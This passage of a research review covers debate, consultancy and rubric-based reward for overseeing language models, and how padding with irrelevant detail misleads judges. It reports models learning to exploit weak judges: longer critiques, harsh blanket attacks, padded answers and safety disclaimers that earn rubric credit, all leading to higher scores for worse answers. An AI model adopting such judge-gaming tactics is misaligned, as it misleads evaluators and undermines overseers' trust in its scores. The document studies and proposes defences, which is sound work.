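Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and Khan and colleagues' study both found that debate led to better verdicts than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that debate beat consultancy, but that it did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

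The most recent human study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which involved 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose again.

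*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. Its 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Judges could question the debaters between rounds, so they could ask how a point was relevant to the claim.

| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
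|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies, while consultancy did not. But part of the 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report may be due to chance, since the people assigned to debate started 10 points below those assigned to consultancy. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

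The length of the debates matters more here. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to write at most 100 words in each of their three turns, to hold the judges' attention. A judge had about 600 words to read, which would take around four minutes at the pace of Tislar and Steelman's readers. The word limit left little room for padding, so the experiment can't show whether debate would still help if the debaters wrote as much as they liked.

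Rahman and colleagues also report how often judges agreed with the consultant. Combining their session counts gives these shares.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges who agreed beforehand | Judges who agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, much like the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Judges were less likely to give up a correct belief when an opponent was present. Those with mainstream views did so in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for this group. For the sceptics, it was only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

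In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored about 50%. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this more realistic case in *Confirmation Bias*. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one model-written argument for each of the two possible answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% right, and the others got 69%. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by copying it.

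In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 of GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually right, and had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received a list of things to look into, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, as the two groups judged 73% and 74% of the answers correctly.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many who found no evidence against the answer took that as a sign that it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may also have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. If so, true but irrelevant details would be particularly harmful, because evaluators can confirm them. An evaluator who looks up whether companies review salaries once a year will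 find that many do, and may then trust the arithmetic more.

For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of the suggestions in its list would lead a novice in a useful direction. A critic that mixes one good objection with several pointless ones could likewise waste a judge's time. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, in which an opponent could have said which points mattered.

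### Automated judges and training by debate

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges, and the results were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably already knew many of the answers and had little to gain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

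These experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. An early training study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that judges were more accurate when the models had this training. Its argument for debate depends on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

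A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides the closest evidence on padding. One model wrote solutions to hard maths problems and also acted as their critic. A weaker, fixed automated judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solution's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A comparison model trained against the same judge without a critic.

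Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who can't measure accuracy can't tell when to stop training.

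This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic began writing much longer replies and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers then limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless it is restricted in some way.

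The main instructions already required the critic to find the one error that changed the outcome, ignore minor issues and confirm correct solutions. Training overrode these instructions. By the end, the critic rarely confirmed that a solution was correct, and it sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in the question. A limit enforced by a reward penalty worked better than an instruction the critic could ignore without penalty.

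The researchers limited the length of the criticisms and rebuttals but not the solutions, so the experiment gives some reason to hope that a critic can cope with a long answer. However, they didn't measure how much of each solution was irrelevant. A word limit is also a crude remedy for padding because it restricts useful explanation as well as irrelevant detail, and a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

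The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, without a critic, than when the judge saw one at a time. The benefit of debate therefore seems to come from the criticism rather than from having a second answer to compare.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models and easier maths problems. The solutions became more accurate, and with a weak judge they improved more than under consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The plots come from a single run, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

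The critic's attacks in that experiment were false or exaggerated, which is a different problem from padding, but they show that debate can replace one kind of mistake with another. A developer who counted only the wrong answers the judge accepted would have missed the correct answers it rejected. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which always rewarded the critic when the judge rejected an answer and let the critic speak last.

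Adding rounds may help. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge much weaker, a rebuttal from the model that wrote the solution kept the judge's verdicts more reliable. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated many answers and kept those the judge rated highest. They also found that extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit. The two groups' results differ on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues got most of the benefit from a fixed critic, while in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs fixed critics did no better than no critic.

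### Juries and shared errors

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris argues that debate is vulnerable to judges' systematic errors because debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury could outvote a member who is swayed by padding if the jurors' errors are largely unrelated, but combining their votes can amplify any bias they share.

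The false positive rates from Wen and colleagues' question-answering task show how this could happen. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. Suppose seven evaluators vote independently on each wrong answer, and each answer is equally convincing. A majority would accept 31% of the wrong answers before training and 80% after it, because voting lowers the error rate when each evaluator is wrong less than half the time and raises it when each is wrong more than half the time.

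Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest among their procedures with human judges. Discussion among the jurors did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Panels of seven automated judges did no better than panels of three. Copies of the same model tended to join the majority during discussion, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of models or of personas helped. Different models might still share a preference for answers that are longer or look more scholarly. A mixed panel would then have the same weakness as a single judge.

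*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests changing the rules of debate instead of the judges. Suppose people answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly, but nobody knows which ones they get wrong. The rules could let the opponent replace the human answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the total, so an argument would win only if it could survive that many human errors. But ε is hard to estimate, because even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could keep leading them to that 1%. Similarly, an error rate measured on plain answers may be far too low for answers padded with irrelevant detail.

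An experiment on padding in debate could use fixed texts, so that the results wouldn't depend on what the models happened to write. Judges would see right and wrong answers, with and without verified padding, each followed by one of four replies of the same length: one naming the error, one naming the padding, one naming both, or one discussing something unrelated. When the answer was right, replies that named an error would have to invent one. If naming the error alone worked as well as naming both, opponents could ignore the padding whenever they could find the error. If naming the padding made judges reject right answers as often as wrong ones, it would be another way to mislead them.

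## Whether scoring against a rubric resists padding

A debate ends with one overall verdict, which padding can influence without the judge noticing. With a rubric, the judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion on a weighted list, such as "gives the final salary as $48,000", and a formula turns these decisions into a score. A sentence that meets no criterion should add nothing to the score, even if it sounds scholarly.

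Developers use rubric scores to train models on open-ended questions that have no single checkable answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives another reason to use them: a developer can see why an answer scored well.

### How the score works

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

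R = [Σ w·g (criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (criteria with w < 0)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, in which case the answer earns the points by avoiding it.

Suppose the rubric for the salary question has four criteria, each with a weight of 1. The answer should say that employees are not back on their original pay, give the final salary as $48,000, explain that the rise applies to the reduced salary, and say that a 25% rise would have restored it. The neutral-facts version of the wrong answer meets none of these criteria, so it scores 0 with or without the sentences about payslips.

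The rubric works less well for comparing two correct answers. A focused answer, "No. A $50,000 salary falls to $40,000 and then rises to $48,000," meets two criteria. A sprawling answer meets three because it gives the same figures and mentions the 25% rise needed to return to $50,000, but it also discusses payslips and salary reviews and gives a wrong date for the federal minimum wage. Adding a penalty criterion with a weight of 2 for false or irrelevant claims reverses the ranking.

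| Answer | Four positive criteria | With the penalty criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 2/4 = 0.50 | (2 + 2)/6 = 0.67 |
| Sprawling | 3/4 = 0.75 | (3 + 0)/6 = 0.50 |

The penalty has to outweigh whatever points the extra material earns. With a penalty weight of 1, the two answers would tie at 0.60. The penalty also applies only once, so further irrelevant sentences would not lower the sprawling answer's score. If one of them happened to meet the last criterion, the score would rise to 4/6, matching the focused answer.

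If a rubric doesn't penalize irrelevant detail, an extra sentence can raise the score but can't lower it. For example, a sentence with a 10% chance of meeting another criterion worth 0.25 adds 0.025 to the expected score. The model writes without access to the rubric, so this scoring encourages it to include anything that might meet a criterion, although plainly useless padding earns no credit.

### What a weak verifier lets through

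These calculations assume that the judge applies each criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using rubrics written by language models. During training, an automated judge, which they call the verifier, checked the answers against the criteria.

The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel had no part in the training.

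Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the answers hadn't done. The verifier's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so it wasn't limited to small models. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

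Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the mistake the verifier made. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 17.9%, the verifier inferred a claim that the answer never made. It would make this mistake if it credited the focused salary answer with explaining that the rise applies to the reduced salary.

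Topical matching, in which the verifier checked only whether the answer was on the right subject and not whether it made the required claim, accounted for 21.1% of the mistakes. Padded answers could benefit most easily from this type of mistake. For example, "The effect of a pay rise depends on what came before it" is on the right subject but doesn't say what the rise applies to. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

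### Higher scores for worse answers

A stronger verifier reduced these errors, but the answers could still get worse. After the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
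|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters compared with 2,100. They covered more of what a complete answer might include, but also contained more errors and more irrelevant material.

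Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content was responsible. Presence-based criteria, which an answer satisfies by containing a given statement or feature, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false claim, made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

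The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can attach that advice to almost any medical answer. The advice may be good, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is correct, so the model was earning credit for something close to padding.

The judges preferred the original model when comparing answers without a rubric, but their instructions were to rate conciseness, mark down padding, and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Their preference therefore shows that strong models can penalise padding when told to look for it, but not that they would do so unprompted, or that people would. The researchers trained each version only once, and their evidence linking presence-based criteria to longer answers is correlational.

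### Small points that outweigh a large mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that padding works more because of the scoring formula than because of the criteria. If a medical rubric has thirty equally weighted criteria, an answer that omits an urgent referral loses only one-thirtieth of the score, and it can regain that by meeting a minor criterion, such as reminding the patient to drink water.

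In the experiment, researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. They measured coverage (the usual rubric score) and appropriateness (a score on separate physician-written criteria that the training didn't use). Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

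The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion covered raised the score by 22.7 points, so training on this reward would encourage longer answers.

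They then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that the answer must meet in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
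| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

Shortening the answers barely helped, which is further evidence that length is a poor measure of the problem. A shorter answer can still focus on easy points. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and giving one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Under these methods, no criterion earns points by itself. But ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's and less appropriate.

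Automated judges also disagreed about how bad the standard training was. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. In creative and other writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, so conclusions from a single judge, or from medicine alone, may not generalise.

### Charging for each unnecessary sentence

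*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of penalizing false or irrelevant material, as in the salary example, and neither helped much. The first added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and one requiring that every claim be correct. The second gave more weight to the existing criteria about what to avoid.

| Reward on medical questions | Rubric coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to the original model | Average characters |
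|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on what to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference, no rubric score | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The general criteria probably failed because each was only one item on a long list and was marked either met or unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues' sample from the same collection had about 26 criteria per question. Once an answer contained one unnecessary sentence, adding another didn't lower its score any further.

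FORK, the method Ryu and colleagues propose, makes each such sentence costly. It combines recall (the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earns) with precision (the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If both sentences of the focused salary answer are necessary, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so the answer scores 0.67. If only three of the sprawling answer's ten sentences are necessary, its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 0.75, so the answer scores 0.43. Ten more irrelevant sentences would lower its score to 0.25.

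An automated judge matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one credit, split equally among its matching sentences, so repeating a point brings no extra credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold the judge sets for that answer. In a test on the original model's answers, removing the 40% of sentences ranked least necessary hardly reduced coverage of the criteria.

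Scoring an answer only on whether its claims are true would reward padding. Ryu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Min and colleagues that scores an answer by the share of its claims that a reliable source supports. If each sentence in the salary example counts as one claim, the short wrong answer scores 0% and the neutral-facts version, with four true sentences out of five, scores 80%. Under FORK, the neutral-facts version would still score 0, since none of the true sentences helps to meet a criterion.

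FORK depends on the rubric to define what is necessary. A sentence such as "The cut brought the salary down to $40,000" helps an evaluator check the answer, but it could count as unnecessary if no criterion called for it. Necessity is also hard to judge. The automated judge's decisions about it correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for its decisions about factual correctness.

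The preference figures also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which penalise padding. One variant of FORK, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the original model 20.7% of the time under those instructions and 88.6% of the time under a different set. FORK itself beat the original model most of the time under both sets (68.0% and 84.8%), so its advantage over the original model is better supported than its advantage over the alternatives.

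The overall preference reward did nearly as well as FORK. For that reward, a judge simply compared the new answer with the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. Much of the protection may therefore come from telling the judge to consider necessity across the whole answer, although FORK covered more of the rubric's requirements.

### Other remedies and their costs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop minor points from making up for a failure on the main one. They give no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion. Where they can, they also have a fixed program make the final decision instead of the judge. A language model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two.

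One test of rubric scoring used questions about images, with 250 bad answers of each kind. Irrelevant answers wrongly received credit 1.5% of the time, plausible wrong answers 5.6%, answers that never stated a conclusion 11.5%, and answers written to fool the judge 18.0%. But an answer that is irrelevant throughout is easy to reject, and the test didn't include wrong answers with irrelevant sentences added.

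A simpler remedy is to leave out part of the rubric at random during training, so that the model can't rely on the same easy points every time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that omitting 30% or 50% of the criteria reduced the exploitation, with no measurable loss on the kind of questions used in training. The method has almost no downside, but it does not penalize irrelevant sentences.

Developers can also watch for when training starts to go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, without running three strong judges.

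Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases to a judge, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. The biases did not include one for padding, but if the same holds for it, a model would easily discover that adding definitions and background raises its score, since good answers often contain them. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found roughly when the exploitation began in all six runs, while simpler monitors missed three.

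Careful checking is expensive because each answer requires many decisions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with classifiers that choose among fixed options and write no explanation. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but in most comparisons they were not significantly more accurate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 training steps with 512 answers each. At about 26 criteria per answer, grading them all requires roughly 4 million decisions. At the average cost per decision in Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison, those decisions would cost about $50 with the classifier Jev and about $16,000 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Checking a whole rubric in one request would cost less, and also checking every sentence would cost more.

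A second judge adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the fast, lower-priced language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

### Rubrics in human hands

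The graders in these training experiments were all language models. People can apply the same kind of criteria consistently, at least on exam questions. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers used yes-or-no criteria to mark models' answers to questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and they agreed on 94.5% of 200 decisions. An automated judge agreed with one reviewer 87.0% of the time and with the other 89.5%, and its main error was to give credit that the reviewers refused. The reviewers' agreement doesn't show that they resist padding, since both could be too generous to the same answer.

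The quality of the rubric matters a great deal. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged which answer was better in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% with rubrics written by Gemini, and guessing would give 50%. A poor rubric can evidently direct careful readers to the wrong things. The experiment compared two kinds of rubric, so it doesn't show whether a good rubric is better than none.

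Nobody seems to have tested whether a rubric, or a claim-by-claim check, keeps padding from misleading people. A test would need four groups, one for each combination of padding or no padding and aid or no aid. If padding raised acceptance of wrong answers from 10% to 16% among people without a rubric and had no effect on people with one, the test would need about 880 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in padding's effect.

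Older research on dilution suggests which aids are worth testing. In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier found that telling participants to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce the dilution effect. The effect disappeared only when they removed the irrelevant items before judging.

Given this evidence, a rubric item on whether everything in the answer is relevant may do little to improve the evaluator's other judgments. Having her delete the irrelevant sentences and then judge what remains looks more promising. In the averaging model, deleting the sentences reduces their weight to zero, which would bring the evaluator in the salary example from 64% back to 20%.

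*The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020) reviews remedies for the same problem in hiring. In one experiment it describes, working adults with hiring experience said that they trusted rumours less than other information and were less likely to use them, but they gave the rumours just as much weight in their decisions. Evaluators who say they ignored padding may be just as unreliable.

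According to Dalal and colleagues, the remedy with the best record is to collect the same relevant information about every candidate and combine it with a simple formula, which is essentially what a rubric does. They also recommend setting fixed rules for using each kind of information, deciding in advance how to make the choice, and considering why that choice might be wrong. Recruiters often dislike formulas and prefer their intuition, and human evaluators might too.

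Even in structured interviews, small talk at the start can leave an impression that affects later scores. A scholarly-sounding opening paragraph could similarly make an evaluator more willing to mark the rubric's criteria as met. To keep the scorer from seeing the padding, one person could delete the irrelevant sentences before another scores the rest. But the person deleting would need to know the subject. In an explanation of a pay cut, a novice might keep a sentence about wage rigidity and delete the one that gives the new salary.
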